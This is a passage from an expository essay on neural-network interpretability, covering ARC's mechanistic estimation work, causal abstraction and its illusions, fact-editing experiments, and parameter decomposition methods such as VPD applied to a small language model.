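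Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied this approach to a transformer of the same design that finds the largest of ten numbers. The method uses much the same tables as the cubic proof. It tracks the range of values that each quantity can take, stores each range as ten averages, and combines the quantities as if they were independent. It estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of only 91.4% for Gross and colleagues' own ten-number networks.

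An estimate like this can be too high, though, which a valid proof rules out. Wu made 100 less accurate copies of the network by adding random noise to its weights, and the estimates for these copies averaged about 2.5 percentage points above the true values.

### Competing with random samples

ARC now calls these results mechanistic estimates, meaning estimates deduced from a network's structure without assuming that the network will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones.

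ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but we run 100 random inputs and get 1 every time. From the samples alone, we would conclude that the average is close to 1. If there are about a million possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate would rise only to about 0.0001, because the runs show the output for just those 100 inputs. It could rise to 1 only after we found a reason in the network's structure why it always returns 1.

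ARC's point is that sampling gives the right answer and shows that there is a reason for it, but doesn't show what the reason is. In a 2026 overview of the research, ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote that they use the word "mechanistic" without having a clear definition of it.

ARC compares its estimates with those from random sampling. The average squared error of sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the network that isn't much longer than the network's weights.

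The conjecture is based on the idea that any reliable pattern in the samples must have a cause. Suppose we estimate from a simple analysis that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs outputs TRUE half the time, but it does so only 49% of the time. Perhaps some of its gates share inputs, which we can include in the explanation. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then there is no deeper reason to find, but once we know which ten inputs matter, we can check all 1,024 combinations.

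The best results so far are for untrained networks. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of networks with random weights. They work through the network one layer at a time and describe the distribution of values in each layer with a few summary statistics. For instance, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running any inputs. The full method also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their values depart from a bell curve.

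For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Trained networks remain an open problem because training creates patterns in the weights that a method designed for random weights won't capture.

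### Three small trained networks

In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo partly to show how difficult trained networks are. The hand-built ten-weight network is a tidied version of one of them. The trained original also has ten weights and gets about one random input in 13,000 wrong.

ARC estimated this error rate from the weights. After rescaling, the difference between the two outputs is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that change from one linear region to another. In the hand-built network, both are always 2. In four of the trained network's six regions, the difference between a₀ and a₁ can only push the output toward the right answer. The other two regions lie around the line where the inputs are equal, and there a₀ and a₁ match to within about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only for inputs in a thin sliver next to this line, about 1 in 2π × 2,048 ≈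 13,000 of all inputs.

Estimating the error rate this precisely would take tens of thousands of random runs. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the close match between a₀ and a₁ in the last two regions. ARC thinks the total plausibly equals the amount of optimisation that went into the network, and considers the network fully understood.

This explanation is essentially a list of linear regions. Such a list explained the hand-built network poorly because all of that network's regions had the same formula. In the trained network the formulas differ, so the list adds some information. ARC would not accept such a list for a much deeper network, since the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

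The second network has 32 weights, finds the second-largest of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to avoid checking every region. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands this network.

The third network has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function and found several. For example, after the network has read 3, 5 and 9, neuron 2 holds about 5, the largest number before the latest one. Neuron 4 holds about 4, the difference between 9 and 5, so the two neurons add up to about 9, the largest number so far. If the next number is 7, neuron 2 changes to 9 and neuron 4 to 0.

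Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neurons 1 and 6 hold the same difference, but each leaves out one earlier position when finding the largest number. Leaving out the largest number is useful because it reveals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

ARC still doesn't regard the trained network as explained. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and no obvious function. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons with neurons in the hand-built network. Its descriptions of the neurons it did identify are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

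The two networks also behave differently. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of inputs and the imitation on only 1%, so the imitation must be right on at least 3.7% of inputs that the trained network gets wrong. The imitation shows how a network could do the task, but it doesn't explain why the trained network fails as often as it does.

ARC challenged others to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. In response, one commenter on its post found a formula that closely fits the signals reaching four of the neurons, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but had not studied much of the rest of the network. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the accuracy. The second commenter was asked to turn these findings into an estimate, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs,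 and posted a longer analysis but was unsure whether it did what was asked. Later in 2026, when ARC announced a contest for estimating the outputs of random networks, it still described efficient estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

Language models provide similar evidence. In a talk titled *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported experiments on estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformers with one to four layers. Methods that examined the network's internals beat simple random sampling, but more sophisticated sampling methods did better still.

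### Can an estimate be right without explaining anything?

A guess of 95% is only 0.3 percentage points from the 432-weight network's true accuracy. Random sampling would need about 5,000 runs to get that close, but the guess doesn't explain how the network works. ARC therefore judges a method by its average error over many networks, such as copies with noise added to their weights. A fixed guess would be inaccurate for most of these.

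An "explanation" could also just contain the answer. ARC noticed that its first version of the matching sampling principle had this flaw, because someone could measure a network's average output and write it down. The current version requires a method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for an explanation of the permitted length to list every answer. For the hand-built ten-weight network, we might ask how often it picks the first position when the first number is 3, or 8, or any other value. A recorded accuracy of 100% doesn't help with most of these questions, but we can answer them all if we know that the network subtracts.

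Even so, results from ARC's contest suggest that a method can do well on many networks without explaining them. In the first main round, entrants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers. One entry, described in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), runs each network on 66,048 inputs, spaced so evenly that the simpler parts of the network's behaviour average out exactly. It also uses exact formulas for the first two layers, but most of its accuracy comes from the choice of inputs, which are the same for every network apart from a random reshuffling. The method is efficient because it exploits features that all such networks share, so we learn little about any particular network from its success.

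*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, found that clever sampling had generally beaten methods that only work through the layers with formulas. The top entries published nothing, so their methods are unknown. The survey also describes an entrant who multiplied the estimates of a simple formula-based method by 0.992. This cut the squared error to about a third and matched a much more detailed method with 1/500 of the computation. The correction works on networks the entrant didn't use to find it, but nobody has derived 0.992 from the mathematics of the networks.

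ARC doesn't treat a good score as proof of insight either. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe a separate prize for the method that most improves ARC's understanding. ARC is less interested in methods that depend on heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants or careful performance optimisation. The factor of 0.992 takes little compute and is accurate and reliable across many networks. If we don't count it as an explanation, that is because someone fitted it to results instead of deducing it from the structure. Whether an estimate counts as an explanation therefore depends largely on the requirement that it be mechanistic, the part of the principle that ARC has not defined precisely.

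A faster proof doesn't necessarily show understanding either. The decision trees of Chang and colleagues made controllers faster to verify without making it obvious how the controllers worked. A calculation can take less work because we have found the reason for its result, or because we have arranged the same cases more conveniently.

The test can also be too strict. Neurons 2 and 4 of the 432-weight network store the largest number seen so far, and someone who knows this can predict how they will respond to the next input. That counts as a partial explanation of the neurons, even though random sampling still estimates the network's accuracy better.

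## Does a successful intervention show that the explanation is right?

A successful intervention supports an explanation but does not show that it is right. If neurons 2 and 4 of ARC's 432-weight network together store the largest number seen so far, changing their values in the middle of a run should make the network behave as if the largest number so far were different. If it didn't, we would have good reason to doubt the explanation. But the experiment can succeed even when the explanation is wrong, especially if a computer has searched through many possible interventions for one that works.

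### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation around interventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation in this theory states a general relationship between a cause and an effect, along with the actual value of the cause. Together, these must imply the effect, much as in Hempel and Oppenheim's account. But the relationship must also show how the effect would change if someone changed the cause, and so answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

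For example, the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire depends on how densely the charge is packed and how far away we measure. We can derive the field from Coulomb's law and use the same law to work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The wire's colour doesn't belong in the explanation, because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field.

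An intervention, in Woodward's sense, can change the effect only by changing the cause. On this account, the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the pole's height, because we could lengthen the shadow by shining a low lamp on the pole and the height would stay the same.

An explanatory relationship doesn't have to be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a formula relating a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The formula is far too rough to be a law, but it is explanatory if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with certain extra amounts of each. Similarly, a rule about one neural network can be explanatory without being a law of nature.

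This account seems at first to exclude relabeling. If we say that the ten-weight network picks the smaller number because it contains a "smaller-number circuit", we can't predict what would happen if P held a different value. We could make that prediction if we said that P and Q store the first number and that the next step subtracts it from the second.

However, a plain list of the weights, in any order, also passes this test. We can use it to predict what would happen after any change to any neuron, including changes too small for "it subtracts" to cover. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, raises this problem for explanations in general. Woodward's theory can show that a high-level explanation is acceptable, but early versions don't seem to show that it is ever better than a detailed physical one, which answers more what-if questions.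 So interventions can show that a description gets the mechanism wrong, but not that a correct description is more than a relabeling. They are most useful for testing a description that is already simpler than the weights.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to run that test. Researchers make matching changes to a network and to a simple algorithm, then check whether the two still agree. With the ten-weight network, it goes as follows:

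1. Propose an algorithm. Ours stores the first number in a variable M, compares M with the second number and picks the smaller.
2. Choose an alignment map, which translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. Ours says that M is P − Q after step one.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source, such as (3, 5) and (8, 9). Run the algorithm on the base, but give M the value it has on the source. The algorithm now compares 8 with 5 and picks the second position.
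4. Make the same swap in the network. On the source, step one gives P₁ = 8 and Q₁ = 0. With these values in place, the base gives P₂ = ReLU(5 − 8 + 0) = 0 and Q₂ = ReLU(−5 + 8 − 0) = 3. The outputs are −3 and 3, so the network also picks the second position.
5. Repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The percentage on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

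The swap is an interchange intervention. Without it, the network picks the first position on both (3, 5) and (8, 9), so the swap produced an answer that neither run would have given. Excluding ties, our algorithm and map score 100%.

A wrong map can fail the same test. Suppose we thought that P alone stored the first number. Take (3, −2) as the base and (−8, 1) as the source. The algorithm compares −8 with −2 and picks the first position. But after step one, P is 0 on the source and Q is 0 on the base, so swapping only P leaves both at 0. The network then outputs −2 and 2 and picks the second position.

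In larger networks, few variables have their own neurons. Researchers therefore let the alignment map recombine the neurons' values into the same number of new values, as long as the step is reversible. They swap one of the new values and convert the result back to neuron values. For P and Q, the new values could be P − Q and P + Q, which are both 3 on the base (3, 5). If we replace the difference with 8, its value on the source, and keep the sum, we get P = 5.5 and Q = −2.5. The network again outputs −3 and 3.

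Apart from a change of scale, this map is a 45-degree rotation of the axes of a graph of P against Q. In larger networks, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds suitable rotations by training the map, adjusting it gradually until swaps in the network produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a success with the hierarchical equality task. In this task, one sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results. In a network trained on the task, researchers could find no groups of neurons that played the role of the two checks, but a rotation revealed variables that did.

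### A map that does the algorithm's work

The test starts to fail when the map is more flexible than a rotation, because such a map can do much more than mix values together.

Suppose someone claims that when the ten-weight network compares two whole numbers from 1 to 10, it stores the first number in two parts. One part is whether the number is in the low half (1 to 5) or the high half (6 to 10), and the other is its place within that half, so 3 is "low, third" and 8 is "high, third". The network then supposedly recombines the parts and compares the result with the second number. In fact, nothing in the network stores the half and the place separately.

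Even so, we can write an alignment map for this algorithm as a table with ten rows, one for each state that P and Q can be in after step one. The state (3, 0) translates to "low, third" and (8, 0) to "high, third". If we take (3, 5) as the base and (9, 10) as the source, and swap only the half, "low, third" becomes "high, third", which the table translates back into (8, 0). The network then compares 8 with 5 and picks the second position, as the algorithm predicts.

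Except for ties, every such swap succeeds. But we worked out which half each number belongs to when we wrote the table, and we used the table to put the 8 together. The network only compared 8 with 5, as it always does.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

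- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs have different internal states at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some internal state from which the later layers will produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since different inputs produce different internal states, a map can in effect look up which input produced a state and then calculate any variable of the algorithm from that input. A swap may give the variables a combination of values that no real input would produce. The map can still calculate the algorithm's output from those values and return an internal state that makes the network give the same output, regardless of how the network ordinarily computes its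 answers.

The ten-weight network violates the second assumption after step two, because the inputs (3, 5) and (4, 6) both leave P at 2 and Q at 0. No map could recover the first number from that state. Large language models discard much less information. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding.

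*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under interventions also doesn't necessarily show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. In our example, the question of which neuron stores the half has no answer.

### Perfect scores for untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training would find one. They compared rotations with maps that were small, reversible neural networks.

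The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the network matched the two-check algorithm much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the results of the checks were no longer present in that layer. With the flexible maps, however, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. The most flexible maps also produced a match of more than 80% on networks with random weights, which had never learned the task.

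The second task was indirect object identification. The model reads a passage in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone. The passage stops just before the recipient's name, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names are repeated in the same order or in reverse. In language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, the flexible maps reached 100% accuracy before the models were trained.

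An untrained model has no mechanism for working out who received the mango, so a perfect score must be due largely to the map. These models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and in this respect the experiments are more worrying than the proof.

No kind of map raised the score much above 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one later step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the network did seem to contain the information.

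How flexible a map had to be to match the model also changed with training. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, but maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that training had built the variable into the model in a simple form, but they say they can't justify this formally.

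They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only rotations, we may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form, but every network passes the test if we allow any map. They know of no principled way to choose a set of maps between these extremes.

### Which maps should count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They argue that even a contrived map gives us real control over a network and lets us correctly predict what it would do if we changed its state. In our ten-row table, for example, the network would pick the second position if we changed its state from (3, 0) to (8, 0). On their view, the network therefore implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but not every true claim of this sort explains much.

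Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the equality task that checks whether the left pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. It never checks the right pair by itself. But the left pair's result and the final answer together determine whether the right pair matches, so a map can compute the missing check from them. To change the result for one pair and not the other, we would have to rewire the part that computes the answer. Geiger and colleagues count this circuit as an implementation of the two-check algorithm, but they wouldn't want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the right pair matches.

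They suggest that such an explanation can't predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the equality task by checking each pair, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to cope when arrows replace one of the pairs. The ten-row table has no row for a first number of 12, but the map P − Q works for 12 and for −3.

Sutter and colleagues also recommend testing whether a map generalises, and one of their experiments shows that testing it on new sentences is not always enough. Their maps for the names task scored well on new sentences with familiar names but poorly on sentences that contained only new names. The proposed algorithm treats all names alike, so a map that had found the algorithm's variable in the network should have worked for any name.

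We could also penalise complex maps by adding the bits needed to state the map to those needed to state the algorithm. P − Q takes very few bits for any range of numbers, while the table needs a new row for every number. The penalty would also favour trained models over untrained ones on the names task, since a simpler map is enough for the trained models. But the total depends on the code we choose for writing down maps, as with any minimum description length. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable off a network's internal states. They tried limiting how much a probe could memorise and measuring its description length, among other remedies, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the matter.

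A stricter solution is to fix the map in advance instead of training it. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) describes a method that simplifies a network by keeping some neurons and replacing others, with a map that just reads off the neurons that remain. Such a map can't perform the algorithm's computation itself, but it may miss a variable spread across many neurons.

Most researchers instead allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues see some sense in this, because later parts of a network can easily read information stored in a linear form. They knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that took a non-linear form, although other researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. A linear map is also too simple to act as a lookup table for inputs, though it can still mislead.

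### Illusions with linear maps

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with a single direction in a network's internal state. Suppose a layer holds two values, a and b. The value a is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, but no later part of the network uses it. Later parts use b, but b is 0 on both prompts. If we copy the layer's whole state from the first prompt into the second, (−1, 0) becomes (1, 0), and the output stays the same.

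Now suppose that we copy only the sum a + b from the first prompt, which is 1, and keep the second prompt's difference a − b, which is −1. This gives the state (0, 1). Since b has changed from 0 to 1, the output changes too. The network didn't use the information that distinguishes the prompts until we connected a to b, even though the changed output makes it look as though the sum carries that information.

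Makelov and colleagues call directions like a "disconnected" and directions like b "dormant". They found a combination of the two in a language model doing the names task, in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further checks and seemed genuine. They expect the illusion to be common in a transformer's layers of ordinary hidden neurons. Such a layer has many more neurons than outputs, so its neurons can change in many ways without affecting anything later.

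Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this need not be an illusion. A direction that a network really uses may overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap doesn't show that anything is wrong.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the second direction doesn't have to be dormant. Its thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that the model uses to choose between "is" and "are". Swapping the combined value then makes it seem that the model uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is singular or plural.

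They found such a "parasite feature" in a real model, Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. That explanation is implausible, but their second example is more worrying. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a one to the tens. A published benchmark had suggested that a model might store this carry as a variable. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, but a slightly more flexible map seemed to succeed. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often worked.

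One direction separated the sums that had a carry from those that didn't, and another, at right angles to it, changed the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. The model apparently makes little use of these two directions when it adds, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

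It is also a warning sign when copying part of a state changes the output more than copying the whole state. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report that on one benchmark the typical score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In our example, copying the sum raises b by 1, copying the difference lowers it by 1, and copying both leaves it unchanged.

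DAS usually trains its map to maximize the effect, so it tends to find parts like these. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the map to match the effect of changing the whole input instead, most of the excess disappeared. Searching for interventions that make an explanation succeed is a weak test of it. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use adversarial ablation on weight components, searching for removals that make the explanation fail.

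In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often such false successes occur by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did not affect the models' behavior on ordinary prompts, but an intervention could activate them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these pushed individual neurons outside their usual range.

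We can't reliably spot these cases by checking whether the intervention has put the network into an unnatural state, because such a state can be harmless. When we swapped P − Q and kept P + Q, Q became −2.5, which no ReLU can output, but the answer was still right for the right reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases like this from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways, but it offers no general method for telling them apart. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that distance from the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying the false successes.

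Liu and Chen's own test forces neurons later in the network to stay within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a task with singular and plural verbs, but only when they barred DAS from using the direction that seemed to be genuine. The low figures are encouraging, but the test could miss many parasite features because it is unreliable when a pathway keeps every neuron within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

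### Changing a fact without finding it

If an intervention can work without a correct explanation, engineers may be able to change a network's behaviour without knowing where that behaviour comes from. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

Causal Tracing is a method for locating facts in a model. For example, a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle's location with "Seattle" at a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.1%. Researchers then restore the original internal values one place at a time. If restoring them at a layer raises the probability of "Seattle" again, that layer appears to hold the fact.

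A second method, ROME, edits the weights of a single layer so that the model states a chosen falsehood instead. Across 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the correlation between an edit's success and how much of the fact tracing had found in the edited layer was close to zero in most layers. At layer 6 it was −0.13, so edits there were slightly less successful when tracing had found more of the fact. One would expect a positive correlation, because an edit should work best in the layer that holds the fact.

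ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little when edits at different layers were compared. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried other versions of the task. In one, which closely resembles tracing, the edit had to make the model state the correct fact despite the noise. The tracing results did help predict where those edits would work, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

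The result shows that a successful edit is poor evidence for where a fact was stored, because edits in other places also succeed. It doesn't show that Causal Tracing locates facts incorrectly. Makelov and colleagues later suggested why edits elsewhere can succeed. They showed that copying a value along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the edited layer never held the fact.

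Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. If an edit really made a model represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy. Checking such consequences is a harder test than checking the edited sentence, because an edit that only redirects one answer is unlikely to change all the related answers correctly.

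## Do parts that sum exactly to the weights explain a language model?

Parts that sum exactly to a language model's weights can help explain the model, but not because of the exact sum. There are infinitely many ways to split the weights like this, and most are as uninformative as reordering the neurons. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that look for a split matching the network's own mechanisms. It is a good test of what exactness contributes to an explanation, because its parts sum to the weights by construction and researchers have now applied it to a whole language model.

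### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but longer than necessary, and that one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. As an example of a better unit, they imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but a single list of numbers, one for each weight in the network, could contain this fact and nothing else. We should be able to subtract those numbers from the weights without changing the output for any text that has nothing to do with the sky.

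APD splits a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. The components should be as simple as possible, and the network should use as few of them as possible on any one input. APD found the right mechanisms in toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components the network would use at a time.

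*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both obstacles. Its method, SPD, uses much smaller pieces and learns which ones each input needs by removing random amounts of the others. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers and found pieces of the language model GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete small language model with a successor to SPD called adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use).

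### How VPD splits the weights

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of values into another. VPD splits each matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents. A rank-one matrix measures how strongly one input pattern is present and adds a proportional amount of one output pattern to the result.

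The four output weights of the ten-weight network form a matrix of this kind. It reads the difference P − Q and writes it unchanged to the first output and with its sign flipped to the second. If P is 2 and Q is 0, it reads 2 and writes (2, −2). Most matrices need many subcomponents. VPD can use more of them than a matrix has rows or columns, because networks seem to pack more patterns into a layer than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

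In symbols, VPD writes each matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each v is a pattern that a subcomponent reads, each u is the pattern it writes, and Δ is whatever remains. The remainder guarantees that the sum is exact, however poor the subcomponents are. Even random subcomponents would sum to the weights once we added the right remainder, so the exact sum is no evidence that the subcomponents are the right ones. To keep the remainder from doing real work, VPD penalises its size and requires the model to work without it.

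VPD also gives each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. An importance of 0 means we could remove the subcomponent at that token, completely or partly, without changing the model's predictions. An importance of 1 means all of it has to stay. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs of the model, so VPD trains another network to predict the importances from the model's internal values.

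Based on the dimensions the paper lists, this other network has more than 500 million weights, over seven times as many as the model it helps to describe. Nobody has explained how this network works, so the decomposition doesn't include a simple rule for when each part matters. We can still test any particular prediction by removing the supposedly unimportant parts.

That test is the core of the method. During training, VPD lowers the importances as far as it can while requiring the model's predictions to stay the same when it partly or fully removes any combination of unimportant subcomponents. With thousands of subcomponents, it can't try every combination. SPD tried random ones, but these are a mild test because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. VPD also searches for the combination that causes the largest prediction error. It calculates how the error would change if it removed slightly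 more or less of each subcomponent, adjusts all the amounts to increase the error, and repeats. This search is called adversarial ablation. Training then changes the subcomponents to reduce the error it finds.

### A lookup table that sums to the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues use their own counterexample to explain why such a strict test is needed. It is the recipe that gave a backwards account of the two-neuron network. The recipe creates one component for every training input, plus one more to make the components sum to the original weights, so it amounts to a lookup table.

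This decomposition would do very well on most of VPD's other requirements. The last component contains everything left over, so the components sum exactly to the weights and the official remainder is zero. Each input needs only one component, and if we remove the others, the output is exactly right on the whole training set.

The table fails when we remove only some of the unimportant components. Suppose the training inputs for the two-neuron network include 2 and 4, and the recipe gives each input its own copy of the component (0, 1, 0, 1), where the first two numbers are incoming weights and the last two are outgoing weights. Either copy alone outputs 2 when the input is 2. If we keep both, the weights add up to (0, 2, 0, 2), and the output is 2 × ReLU(2 × 2) = 8. Keeping the component for 4, which was supposed to be irrelevant to the input 2, makes the output four times too large.

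A better decomposition has one component for each neuron, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1). These also sum to the original weights, (1, −1, 1, 1). On the input 2, the second neuron outputs zero, so halving or removing its component leaves the output at 2. On −3, the first neuron outputs zero, so halving or removing its component doesn't change the output either.

We can also combine explanations of different inputs. The first neuron's component explains the output on 2, and the second's explains the output on −3. Together they make up the whole network, which is right on both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build an account of the whole model from explanations of single inputs, which would be impossible without this property.

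The removal test doesn't exclude every useless decomposition, though. If we treated the entire network as a single component that is important on every input, the decomposition would sum to the weights and pass the removal test, because there would be nothing to remove. VPD therefore needs a separate requirement that the parts be simple.

There is also evidence that VPD avoids lookup tables in practice. If it created a subcomponent for every special case, it should use more of them when more are available. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available subcomponents, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs. Transcoders, the substitutes that can treat a common training input as a special case, used nearly all the units available to them.

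### The parts of a small language model

The language model in the main experiment has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD decomposed its 24 main matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights, but not the large table that converts tokens into internal values and back. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 of them matter for each token.

The full list of subcomponents is not clearly shorter than the weights. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on the matrix, so the whole list takes between 15 and 38 million numbers. The description is shorter for a single token, because 205 subcomponents take fewer than 800,000 numbers.

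Together, the subcomponents reproduce the model well, even without the remainder. The original model's average loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, is 2.71, and the subcomponents' loss is 2.72. If we keep only the subcomponents with an importance above zero for each token, the loss rises to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents that VPD labels as important therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

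We can see both the appeal and the limits of the method in a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction likely. When they simply switched off all the other subcomponents, they needed only six, which form two chains:

- Four subcomponents start from "princess" and pass on the information that the subject is female. The last of them raises the probability of "her". When the researchers removed it from the full model, the top prediction became "his".
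- Two subcomponents detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a probability of 89.5%, compared with the model's 58.6%, so they can't fully explain the model's prediction. When adversarial ablation set how much of each remaining subcomponent to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%.

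When Bushnaq and colleagues required the prediction to survive adversarial ablation, the set grew from 6 subcomponents to 150, and they did not try to understand all of them. The two chains were still the strongest influences, but the other subcomponents probably matter too, partly because they suppress competing predictions. The set was still incomplete, since a further adversarial search lowered the prediction's probability to 44.3%.

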